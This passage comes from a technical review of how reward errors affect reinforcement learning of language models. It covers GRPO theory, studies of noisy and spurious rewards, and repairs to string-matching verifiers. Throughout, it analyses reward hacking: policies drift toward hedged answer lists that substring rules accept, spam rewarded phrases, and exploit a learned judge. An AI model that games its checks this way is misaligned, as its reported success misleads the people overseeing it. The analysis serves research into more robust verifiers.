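Both values of J are positive, so a policy that could write only short answers would learn to get more of them right, and so would one that could write only lists. But when a policy can write both, the reward favors lists, because subtracting the group mean removes a only when a is the same for every answer, and here it is 0.02 for short answers and 0.60 for lists. In a large group with equal numbers of each, lists have an average advantage of about +0.31 and short answers about −0.31.

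If accuracy within each style stays fixed, a gradual shift toward lists has these effects:

| Share of lists | Right answers | Expected reward | J over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 13% | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Accuracy falls from 40% to 10% while the reward nearly doubles. J stays well above zero the whole time, so someone who measured it on fresh answers at any point and assumed the errors were random would conclude that training was working. The formula for random errors fails because it treats a and b as fixed, while the policy can raise its reward by moving to a style with a higher a.

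The outcome depends on how often the rule accepts wrong lists. If it accepted fewer than about 26% of them instead of 60%, short answers would earn more than lists. Short answers would also earn slightly more than the lists in the table if the policy got at least 80% of the short answers right.

### What the published theory assumes

The mathematics of random reward errors was developed before it was applied to language models. Wang, Liu and Li (2018) studied programs that learn from rewards in games and control tasks in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. Their confusion matrix lists the probability of observing each possible reward given the true one. For a reward of 1 or 0, its entries are a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. They assume that these probabilities do not depend on the program's situation.

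Each observed reward can be replaced with a corrected value whose average equals the true reward. With these corrected rewards, Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, provably converges to the best policy. The proof requires a finite set of situations and actions, and the matrix of error probabilities must be known and invertible. With two reward levels, the matrix is invertible unless the error rates a and b add up to 1.

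The correction makes the rewards more variable. The upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/J², which is 1.7 when J is 0.76 and 100 when J is 0.1. As a + b approaches 1, the bound on the variance grows without limit. GRPO's normalization would cancel such a correction, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards.

When the matrix of error rates is unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate it by observing the reward for the same action many times. This works if the errors vary between observations. But a substring or token-overlap rule gives the same answer the same score every time, so repeated scoring won't reveal that it has accepted a wrong answer.

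Everitt and colleagues had already proved that any learning program can be misled if nothing is assumed about how its rewards go wrong. Wang and colleagues cite this theorem and avoid the problem by assuming random flips. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards and to errors that change which policy earns the most, as happens in the example of the lists.

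Rad and colleagues deal with GRPO directly. They treat each question as a choice between a few recurring ways of solving it, some right and some wrong. In their simplest version, with one of each, the probability p of a wrong answer changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. When J is positive, p falls toward zero. When J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and when J is negative, p rises toward one. The paper's title refers to the conclusion that errors change the rate of learning but not its fate, provided J is positive. As a rough guide, Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps needed.

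The equation describes small updates averaged over very large groups, and it follows one question at a time. It applies only if the policy occasionally answers correctly. J may vary over time, but at any moment the chance of a reward error can depend only on whether the answer is right. The list example breaks this condition, and the equation would predict rising accuracy there, although accuracy fell.

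Even with random errors, the guarantee about the final outcome holds only without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. With the penalty, Rad and colleagues find that p settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J moves this point closer to the starting policy, so errors reduce the final accuracy and longer training cannot make up for it.

The theory also predicts how learning slows near the end. Without false negatives, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With false negatives, it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t, because the rule keeps penalising some right answers even when almost no wrong ones are left.

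Rad and colleagues tested the theory by adding random errors to the rewards of a small coding model, and they cite this prediction to explain one result. At a J of 0.3, the model trained with only false negatives finished at 16.0% accuracy, and the one trained with only false positives finished at 14.6%. But the prediction is that learning should be faster without false negatives, which would favor the second model. It also concerns a policy that is almost always right, whereas this model started at 12.8% accuracy.

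The advantage formula explains the result better. If the training problems were about as hard for the model as the test problems, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers in groups of eight would have started at 0.75 with false negatives and 0.60 with false positives. These values match the order of the two results, although real training problems vary in difficulty and the two scores are close.

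No comparable theory yet covers errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field. They conclude from the experiments they reviewed that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Egashira and colleagues identify two factors that help predict the outcome, which are how often the policy initially produces the trigger and the trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage a perfect verifier would give responses containing it. In an even mixture of short answers and lists, the conditional advantage of lists is about −0.35. In their experiments, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to ruin the policy, while rare ones tended to disappear.

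The equation of Rad and colleagues suggests why the rarity of lists might protect a policy. If p is the share of lists instead of the share of wrong answers, and the difference in average advantage between the styles, with its sign reversed, replaces J/σ, the rate of change still scales with [p(1 − p)]². Lists that make up 1% of the answers would then spread about 600 times more slowly than lists that make up half. In the meantime, the policy might learn to get 80% of its short answers right, after which lists would no longer have an advantage. However, a real model uses the same weights for every question, so a habit of listing that is rewarded on one set of hard questions could spread to others much faster than this calculation suggests.

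## How much reward error have training runs tolerated?

Most experiments on reward error use math problems, where researchers can start with a fairly reliable reward and add errors at a known rate. Some models kept most of their improvement when the reward was wrong on 40% of the problems, and a few improved even when the reward was unrelated to the right answer. In later studies, researchers dispute whether these results show real tolerance to error.

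### Two corrections for random errors

Cai and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems with GRPO. They accepted each wrong answer with probability a = 0.1 and rejected each right one with probability b = 0.2. They tried two ways of correcting for these errors.

The backward correction replaces the reward r with a value whose average equals the true reward, as Wang, Liu and Li had done for Q-learning:

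$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

The forward correction leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies each response's update by b if the response was accepted and by b − 1 if it was rejected.

| Verdict | Original reward | Backward-corrected reward | Forward weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1 | 1.29 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |

With the forward correction, the average weight is 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable, which raises the probability of right ones. The forward correction needs only b, which is usually easier to estimate than a.

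Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. It is less clear that using the error rates caused the improvement. GRPO's normalisation would cancel either correction, so the researchers stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtracted the average corrected reward of the other rollouts. This cancels a and leaves the ordinary difference in reward multiplied by 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.43 here. The forward weight equals the original reward minus the constant 1 − b, and subtracting a constant does not change the expected update.

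Neither correction therefore changes the average direction of an unnormalised update. The gain over ordinary GRPO may come from the size of the updates, from clipping, or from dropping the normalisation. A run with the uncorrected reward and the same unnormalised updates could separate these causes. The forward correction gave nearly the same results when the researchers supplied a wrong value of b, as expected if the value matters little. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, and overestimating them makes the updates larger.

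### Appeals against rejected answers

The same study tested the natural errors of a rule that extracts a boxed answer and checks whether it is numerically equal to the reference. Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of the answers the rule rejected to TinyV, a small language model that checks answers. If TinyV accepted an answer, its decision overrode the rule's rejection.

These appeals also give an estimate of b. Suppose the rule accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and TinyV reviews six of the rejected answers and accepts one. At that rate, an estimated ten of the 60 rejected answers are false negatives. Adding the 40 accepted answers gives 50 right answers, so b is 10/50, or 20%. This estimate assumes that the rule accepts almost no wrong answers and that TinyV's verdicts are right.

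The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Rule | Judge model | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

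The judge model gave worse rewards than the rule for all four models, and training with it left the Llama model less accurate than before. Appeals alone also lowered the average for three models. TinyV may have accepted some wrong answers, replacing the rule's false negatives with false positives.

Using appeals with the forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule. These gains are averaged over five seeds, so they are more credible than results from single runs, but the corrected runs again used a different form of GRPO update.

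### When errors depend on format

Cai and colleagues also varied the error rate with the format of the model's answer. They accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but rejected 5% of right answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones, such as decimals or answers without a box. They computed each verdict from the response's text, so the same response to the same problem always received the same reward.

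The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 20.3% before training. Uncorrected training reduced this to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Accuracy fell without a correction even though J was positive for both groups of formats (0.75 for low-risk and 0.35 for high-risk), as in the invented example of short answers and lists.

The recovery is also surprisingly large, because both corrections assume the same error rates for every answer and so cannot remove the difference between formats. Here too, the change to GRPO's update may have mattered more than the estimated rates.

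### Reversing the reward for whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the reward for a random share of questions, so wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

With clean rewards, the model's accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. When the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, accuracy still peaked at 72.02%, but when they were reversed for 50%, training collapsed. This agrees with the theory for random errors, because J averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 over the questions in the 40% run and zero in the 50% run.

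Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on individual responses to do little more than slow training. Qwen2.5-3B tolerated the errors about as well as the larger model. Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from clean rewards and tolerated errors poorly, so the researchers limit their conclusion to models that already reason well.

A response with a wrong answer may still contain useful reasoning. To test this, one experiment ignored the answer and rewarded 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Each occurrence earned 0.025, up to a total of 1, and a penalty discouraged repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% and then declined. The model avoided the repetition penalty by revisiting its reasoning from new angles, and it kept doing so until it ran out of space to give an answer. In one printed example, it had already found the right answer before it ran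 out of space.

Lv and colleagues also measured the effect of natural errors in learned reward models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended requests, using reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers to 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85% reward model had a net advantage of only 4 points over the one trained with the 75% model, but the 65% model produced a clearly worse policy.

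### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and replaced the reward entirely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training and rose with all five rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
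| An answer labelled wrong that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of responses) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained from wrong labels and from the box reward. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 mostly stayed level or got worse when trained on random rewards or wrong labels. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when rewarded for right answers. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to behaviors the models learned in pretraining.

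One such habit is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, although the model cannot run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of its other responses. After training on any of the weak or random rewards, it wrote code in at least about 90% of responses. Across all the rewards, questions on which it switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain.

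When the researchers forced each response to begin "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding every response that contained the string "python" made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write code in over 99% of its responses within 20 steps, and accuracy rose at least as much as with the forced sentence.

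Code is only part of the explanation. When responses containing Python earned no reward, the box reward stopped helping, but rewarding matches to the wrong labels still raised MATH-500 accuracy by as much as before. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels were close to the right answers, and that the model still had to produce a clear final answer to match them.

### How a random reward can change a model

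A random reward gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so it should not favour any kind of response. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its earlier value.

Suppose the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's earlier probability. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%. A token with a probability of 90% reaches the lower limit at 72% but can never reach the upper one, which would be 108%. Clipping can therefore stop the 90% token from falling but not from rising. If random rewards push that token up and down equally often, training slightly favors what the model already tends to write.

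When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. The runs varied widely with the random seed, and some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly holds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are.

In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which favours a model's common habits whether they are good or bad. Clipping helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B because the model's most common approach was also its more accurate one. Shao and colleagues also state that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

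### Memorised problems and low starting scores

A model may also have seen the test problems during pretraining. A random reward could then raise its score by making it recall memorised answers more often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to this kind of data contamination. It tests random rewards, rewards for every wrong answer, and rewards for the model's most common wrong answer.

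Results on newer problems give the objection some support. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and about 10 each from random rewards, wrong labels and the box reward. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The newer problems may also have been harder, which would reduce every gain.

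Other observations are harder to explain by memorised answers. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. But it stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story, so its method may still have depended on familiar wording. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that its training problems are not in the datasets listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model may still have seen the test problems.

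*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model and links certain layers to a switch from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. This assumes part of the conclusion, because genuine learning also turns wrong answers into right ones.

Separately, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, measure their gains from starting scores that are too low. They argue that training should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training. The forced Python sentence alone raises the score by 15.0 points, compared with 21.4 from random rewards.

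The same problem affects the flipped-reward experiment. Lv and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, while Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% with a different prompt. Much of the rise to 72% may therefore have come from the model learning to follow the prompt's format.

### Labels that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 labels from a dataset that Shao and colleagues had meant to contain only wrong answers, and found that eight were right. These were false negatives of the matching rule. Some problems had several valid answers but only one reference, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

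They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, then used a rule and a GPT-5 judge to find labels that matched one of them. Removing the problems with matching labels cut the dataset by 16.4%, leaving 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 examples found no errors by the judge. The procedure may still have missed some right labels, because if the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right labels only about 1% of the time.

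Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition, after training only on wrong labels than after training on right ones. Training only on wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong labels did less damage, and with 10% wrong, accuracy was about 1.5 points lower than with right labels.

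The wrong labels were answers the model itself had often given, so it could match them easily. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, while its responses became shorter. It still did slightly better than the untrained model with a single attempt per problem, but its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower with several attempts, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

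Training on labels drawn at random from 1 to 1,000 did much more damage than rewarding a random half of the responses, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. A response would rarely match such a label, and almost every match would be accidental. In a group of 16 responses, a single accidental match receives an advantage of +3.87, which may explain the greater damage.

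When half the labels were wrong, all five alternatives to standard GRPO finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO trained on correct labels. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang gave the true error rates. Those rates are averages, so they don't show which questions have wrong labels.

Methods from ordinary classification do not transfer easily either, according to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026). Some estimate how often one class is mistaken for another, but free-form answers have no fixed set of classes. Others trust examples with a small training loss, but under GRPO a small loss may only mean that all the responses to a question received the same reward.

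Zhu and Kang also studied natural errors in BIRD, the dataset of database queries. They reviewed 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original or the corrected examples, rewarding queries that returned the same result as the reference. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

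### How large is the disagreement?

The reported losses are closer than the papers' titles suggest. These are the differences from training on clean rewards, measured on MATH-500:

| Study | Model | Error in the reward | Points below clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | reversed on 40% of questions | 3.8 |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50% of labels wrong | about 3 |
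| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | all labels meant to be wrong | 5.0 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | random | 7.7 |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | all labels wrong after checking | 9.0 |

The dispute over how much reward error training can tolerate is partly about whether to compare a trained model with its starting point or with the same model trained on clean data. Lv and colleagues describe a loss of 3.8 points as strong robustness because the model had improved by 67 points. Zhu and Kang describe a similar loss as destructive because clean labels would have avoided it.

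The two results for labels that were all supposed to be wrong differ by 4.0 points. Right labels left in the original dataset may not explain the whole difference. Zhu and Kang found losses of 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points at 100%. If the loss changed linearly between those values, reducing the share of wrong labels from 100% to 84% would recover only about 1.5 points. Chance or differences in training could account for the rest.

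Studies also disagree about whether wrong labels teach more than the format. Shao and colleagues found that training with wrong labels scored about 10 points higher than training with the format-only box reward after 300 steps, but only 2 points higher after 150 steps (73.6% and 71.4%). The larger lead may partly reflect a drop in the box reward run's score late in training.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the reference answers were replaced with the model's most common wrong answer. For Llama in mathematics, the training reward rose nearly identically at every error rate, which indicates that the model was learning the wrong answers. Models that reached a high training reward quickly tended to tolerate errors less well.

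Some of those replacements may have been correct answers that the checking program rejected, as happened in the earlier dataset. Even if all of them were wrong, a Qwen model could improve on its starting point and still do worse than it would have with clean labels.

### From mathematics to matching rules

These experiments do not directly establish a safe error rate for string matching. The average error rates in EVOUNA were no higher than those Cai and colleagues introduced at random, but a policy can change a string rule's error rates by wording its answers differently. Experiments with random errors may therefore overstate the harm from rejecting right answers, which the policy can learn to reword, and understate the harm from accepting wrong ones, which it can learn to repeat.

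The rewards for reasoning phrases and for the string "python" are more like substring matching, because the model could learn exactly what earned them. Within 20 steps it was using Python in almost all of its responses, and it eventually produced so many reasoning phrases that it stopped reaching an answer. Both rewards helped at first because they encouraged text that went with good reasoning in Qwen models, but listing names in an answer field has no similar benefit.

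A poor reward may also help less on factual questions. A model can solve more mathematics problems by more often using a method it has already learned. But if it hasn't learned who founded a company, a better style of reasoning won't supply the name, although a search agent could still learn to search more often.

The results for wrong labels apply more directly, because exact match, substring match and token F1 all compare answers with a stored reference and so reward answers that repeat its mistakes.

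## What can replace or repair a matching rule?

The simplest repairs change a few lines in the scoring program. Others take more computation because they have a language model check some or all of the answers. Most of these repairs reduce one kind of error but leave another unchanged or increase it.

### Repairs to the string rule

Suppose again that the reference is "James Madison". A person would accept "President James Madison" and reject "not James Madison" and "James Madison or James Monroe". The repairs give these scores:

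| Rule | "President James Madison" | "not James Madison" | "James Madison or James Monroe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring match, whole response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Substring match, marked field only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, at word boundaries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a three-word limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match, with the full title as an alias | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Checking only a marked answer field stops the rule from rewarding a name that appears only in the reasoning, but a response can still list all three answers in that field. Requiring matches to fall on word boundaries keeps "12" from matching "1812", but it makes no difference when a response lists all three answers.

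If an answer can be at most one word longer than the reference, the limit allows a title and excludes the two names, but it also allows the word "not". A program could reject any answer whose extra words include "not" or "or", but a model can also hedge by separating alternative answers with a comma.

Aliases work best with exact match, because each one makes the rule accept one more right answer and nothing else, but someone has to think of them. With a substring rule, each alias is one more string that a wrong answer might contain. If "Madison" is an alias for James Madison, the rule also accepts "Dolley Madison", his wife.

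*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao et al., 2026) combines several of these repairs. Its program compares only the text in a marked answer block with the reference and its aliases. Wrong, refused and empty answers all receive the same penalty, so a model gains nothing by leaving the block empty. A further penalty grows with excess length, but it applies to the whole response, so it would hardly affect an answer that lists two names.

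They also scored each sentence by how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% were correct when the pair never appeared together and 81% when the pair appeared together at least 20 times. The count doesn't depend on how the two are related, so "Madison succeeded Monroe" gets the same score as "Monroe succeeded Madison".

Accuracy rose for all six models on all five tests, but the sentence scores may account for much of that, so the result does not show how well the repaired rule works alone. Training with such checks was also fast, averaging 1 hour 49 minutes for two of the models, compared with about 10 hours for the most accurate alternative, which used a neural network to check each sentence.

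### Leaving out questions that are hard to check

A designer can also keep the rule and remove the questions it scores badly, such as those with long or free-form answers. The Madison question would stay in the dataset, and its three answers would get the same scores as before. Removing questions reduces false negatives but also narrows the range of questions the model trains on.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that training only on problems with easily checked answers can make models worse at problems with hard-to-check answers. They trained each of two Qwen models separately on 5,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers and on 5,000 that often caused false negatives. All runs used Prime Verifier, a rule-based program that recognises some equivalent formulas. On a test of about 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, the models trained on the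 easy-to-check set scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower than those trained on the other set. Averaged over three ordinary tests, one was 1.6 points behind and the other 1.6 points ahead.

Half of the hard-to-check test came from the same collection as the hard-to-check training set, so the difference may partly reflect familiar material. The problems probably also differed in more than the form of their answers.

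*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based verifier matters more when the training answers are harder to check. A project that keeps only short numerical answers may therefore gain little from a better verifier, but a project that keeps the difficult questions will probably need one.

### Taking the higher of two scores

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QwenLong-L1*, trained models to answer questions about long documents and gave each answer the higher of two scores:

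$$r=\max(r_{\text{rule}},\,r_{\text{judge}})$$

The first score is exact match on the extracted answer. The second comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that takes the question and both answers as input and judges whether the answers are equivalent. Exact match rejects all three Madison answers, so the result for each depends on the judge, and a good judge would accept only the first.

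The maximum rewards every answer that either check accepts. It therefore rejects a right answer only if both checks do, but it makes every false positive that either check makes. Suppose the rule accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the judge accepts 5% and rejects 10%, and their errors are independent:

| Condition for the reward | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
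|---|---|---|---|
| The rule accepts | 1% | 20% | 0.79 |
| The judge accepts | 5% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Either accepts | 6% | 2% | 0.92 |
| Both accept | 0.05% | 28% | 0.72 |

The maximum has the highest J, so it would be the best choice if the errors were unrelated to wording. But a policy can learn to repeat a wrong answer that a verifier accepts, and under the maximum only one verifier has to accept it. Each added judge therefore lets more wrong answers through. If five independent judges each accept 5% of wrong answers, the maximum accepts 23% of them.

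For the same reason, the first check has to be strict. If a substring rule replaced exact match, it would accept "not James Madison", and the judge could not overrule it.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured both effects on mathematics answers, using the same small Qwen model as the judge and Hugging Face's Math-Verify as the rule. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and on 1,000 of them it agreed closely with two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93). These figures, in percent, follow from the study's precision and recall:

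| Dataset | Right answers rejected: rule | Right answers rejected: maximum | Rewarded answers that were wrong: rule | Rewarded answers that were wrong: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| ORZ-Math | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

Adding the judge removed a third to two-thirds of the false negatives, but the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose four- to sixfold. Of the answers the rule rejected but the judge then accepted, 20% to 43% were wrong.

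In *QwenLong-L1*, reinforcement learning with the combined reward raised average accuracy on seven tests from 65.0% to 68.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 68.7% to 70.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Wan and colleagues varied the warm-up, the schedule and the choice of questions, but not the reward, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the judge.

They scored their tests the same way, but with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. *LoongRL* follows that evaluation, so a judge probably graded its tests too. If so, the two-way rule's lead over exact match and a judge model on those tests is more credible.

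### Asking a judge only about rejected answers

When the rule has accepted an answer, the judge cannot change the maximum of their two scores. A program can therefore call the judge only after the rule rejects an answer and get the same rewards with less computation. Cai and colleagues used TinyV, a small checker, in this way.

Xu and colleagues built it after measuring how often Prime Verifier rejects right answers. They had a seven-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. Prime Verifier marked 226,000 boxed answers wrong, but two larger language models both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be right. The researchers checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

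The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all responses as the paper's abstract says, so the program's false-negative rate must be much lower. The run produced about a million responses, of which at most about 774,000 passed. If nearly all of those were right, the program rejected about 10% of the right answers, or somewhat more if many responses had no boxed answer. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, as with "odd" for "any odd number of participants".

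False negatives were more common on the difficult problems that Xu and colleagues chose for training, at about 20% of rollouts. Early in one run, the rule accepted no right answer in half of the groups, compared with 35% for the language models. Under the rule, the 15% of groups in which only the language models accepted a right answer would have given the policy no signal, or a misleading one if a wrong answer had passed.

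TinyV itself is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them right. It replies only "True" or "False" and added about 6% to the training time. A version that reasoned before replying performed about as well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19. These are the final scores, in percent:

| Model | Reward | Hard-to-check test | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
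|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | rule | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | rule and TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | rule | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | rule and TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

Nearly all of the clear improvement is on the hard-to-check test, which a language model graded. Prime Verifier graded the other three tests and may have rejected correct answers in forms that TinyV had rewarded during training, so those scores could understate the gain. However, the rule was known to fail on the training problems, and TinyV would have less to correct in an ordinary dataset. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, appeals to TinyV alone helped only one of four models.

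*From Accuracy to Robustness* compared several judges in the same role. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on two mathematics datasets and on WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers subjects such as physics and finance. The first two rows show average scores on six mathematics tests, and the third shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Training data | Rule alone | With an untrained judge | With *General-Reasoner*'s verifier | With the study's own fine-tuned judge |
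|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | – | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | – | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The judges in the two middle columns helped every time, and the gain was largest on WebInstruct-Verified, where the rule accepted only 47% of the right answers. The untrained judge increased training time by about a quarter. These results come from the best checkpoints of single runs, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the pattern is consistent. The last column is the exception because the policy learned to exploit that judge.

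### Grading an answer by how well it predicts the reference

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, do without a second model. Their reward, CER for short, uses the policy's own probabilities to measure whether an answer and the reference tend to follow from the same reasoning. For a question q, the policy writes M pieces of reasoning, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>M</sub>. After each one, the program computes the probability that the policy would end with its answer a and the probability that it would end with the reference a\*. The reward is

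$$R(a,a^*)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi(a\mid s_j,q)\,\pi(a^*\mid s_j,q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi(a\mid s_j,q)}$$

This is the average probability of the reference, with more weight on the reasoning that makes the answer likely. In an invented example with three pieces of reasoning, the first is sure of Madison, the second leans towards him and the third settles on Monroe:

| Answer | Probability after the first | After the second | After the third | Reward |
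|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Madison (reference) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.71 |
| President James Madison | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.67 |
| James Madison or James Monroe | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 |
| James Monroe | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| not James Madison | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The reward handles the title and the negation well without a rule for either, but it handles the hedge poorly. The hedge follows only from the undecided reasoning, which still gives the reference a probability of 0.60, so the hedge scores almost as high as the right answer.

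Wrong answers close to the reference can also earn credit. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, where the reference is 14, the answer 14 earned 0.752, 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing. They attribute the credit for 13 to its closeness to 14. But the formula doesn't measure numerical distance, so the more direct explanation is that similar reasoning leads to both numbers.

Xiao and colleagues prove that CER, averaged over the policy's own answers, equals the probability of an exact match. The two rewards therefore have the same average, but exact match rewards only the reference string, while CER gives some reward to every answer that shares the reference's reasoning.

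The two objectives have the same average value whatever the model's weights are, so they would normally produce the same updates. CER's updates differ because the researchers treat the reward as a fixed number and ignore how it changes with the weights. This allows training to reinforce "President James Madison" in addition to the reference itself.

They trained two Qwen3 base models on MATH or on 50,000 university-level questions from other subjects. The average scores on six tests, in percent, were:

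| Training data | Model | Exact match | Math-Verify | *General-Reasoner*'s verifier | CER | Math-Verify and CER averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
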